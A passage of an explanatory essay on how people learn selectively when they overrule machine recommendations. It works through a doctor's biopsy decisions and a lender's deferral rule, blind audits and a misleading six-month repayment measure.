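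The opposite mistake can happen when many patients need a biopsy and the machine is worse than the doctor. Most of the biopsies it recommends are justified, so her trust grows. She doesn't find out which patients it wrongly advised her not to biopsy, and she may become permanently convinced that it is better than she is.

This result is theoretical and assumes that the doctor never performs a biopsy just to test the machine. But it offers an alternative to the common explanation that people overrule machines because they dislike them. *Machines can make better decisions than humans, but how do we know* (2023), an account of the research, quotes Gurkan's advice to learn from machines "constantly, not just selectively".

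The lender's officers would learn just as selectively. If an officer refuses an applicant whom a model recommended, the lender makes no loan, so the officer never finds out whether the model was right.

### A full division of roles at the lender

Suppose the lender now assigns all five jobs. Its owners choose profit as the aim and full repayment as the measure. The model trained on past approvals judges 1,000 salaried and 1,000 self-employed applicants. Loan officers decide any case where the model's confidence is below 85%. Auditors examine 100 randomly chosen self-employed applicants whom the model refuses, without seeing its verdict, and the lender records the results.

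The deferral rule sends the wrong cases to the officers. The model gives salaried applicants an 80% chance of approval, so it is 80% confident in approving them. It gives self-employed applicants a 10% chance, so it is 90% confident in refusing them. The officers therefore receive all the salaried applicants, whom the model was right to approve, and none of the self-employed. A higher threshold would not help much, because the officers would refuse 90% of the self-employed anyway.

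The audit is the remaining safeguard, and its result depends on what counts as a careful check. In this version of the example, 20 of every 100 self-employed borrowers miss a payment in the first six months because their income is irregular, but 12 of those 20 catch up and repay in full.

| Careful check | Result for 100 refused applicants | Lender's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| A second officer reads the application | 10 approved | Keep refusing the group |
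| The lender makes the loan and counts missed payments for six months | 80 with no missed payment | Keep refusing the group |
| The lender makes the loan and waits for full repayment | 92 repaid | Start lending to the group |

The second officer is independent of the model but learned the same practice as the officers whose decisions trained it. A random, blind audit of this kind would estimate very accurately how often an officer would have approved the refused applicants, but that is not what the owners want to know.

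Making the loans is a form of exploration that replaces the officer's opinion with an outcome. As before, about a hundred random loans are enough to suggest that the group's repayment rate is above the 85% needed to break even. The loans need ordinary terms, since a high interest rate could itself cause defaults.

The six-month check avoids the three-year wait for full repayment, but it is a poor measure of whether borrowers will repay in full. If the lender made 1,000 audit loans instead of 100, it would find that about 80% of borrowers had missed no payments, with a margin of error of only 2.5 points. The lender would then be almost certain that the group falls short of 85%, and it would be wrong. Prediction-powered inference would not help, because it corrects the AI's verdicts towards whatever the auditors record, so if the six-month measure is 12 points too low, the corrected estimate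 will be too.

The lender can discover that missed payments are a bad measure only by following some of the audit loans to the end of their term. After three years it will see that 12 of the 20 borrowers who missed an early payment repaid in full, and the owners can change the measure. Until then, the owners must choose between refusing a group that may be profitable and lending to it on incomplete evidence.
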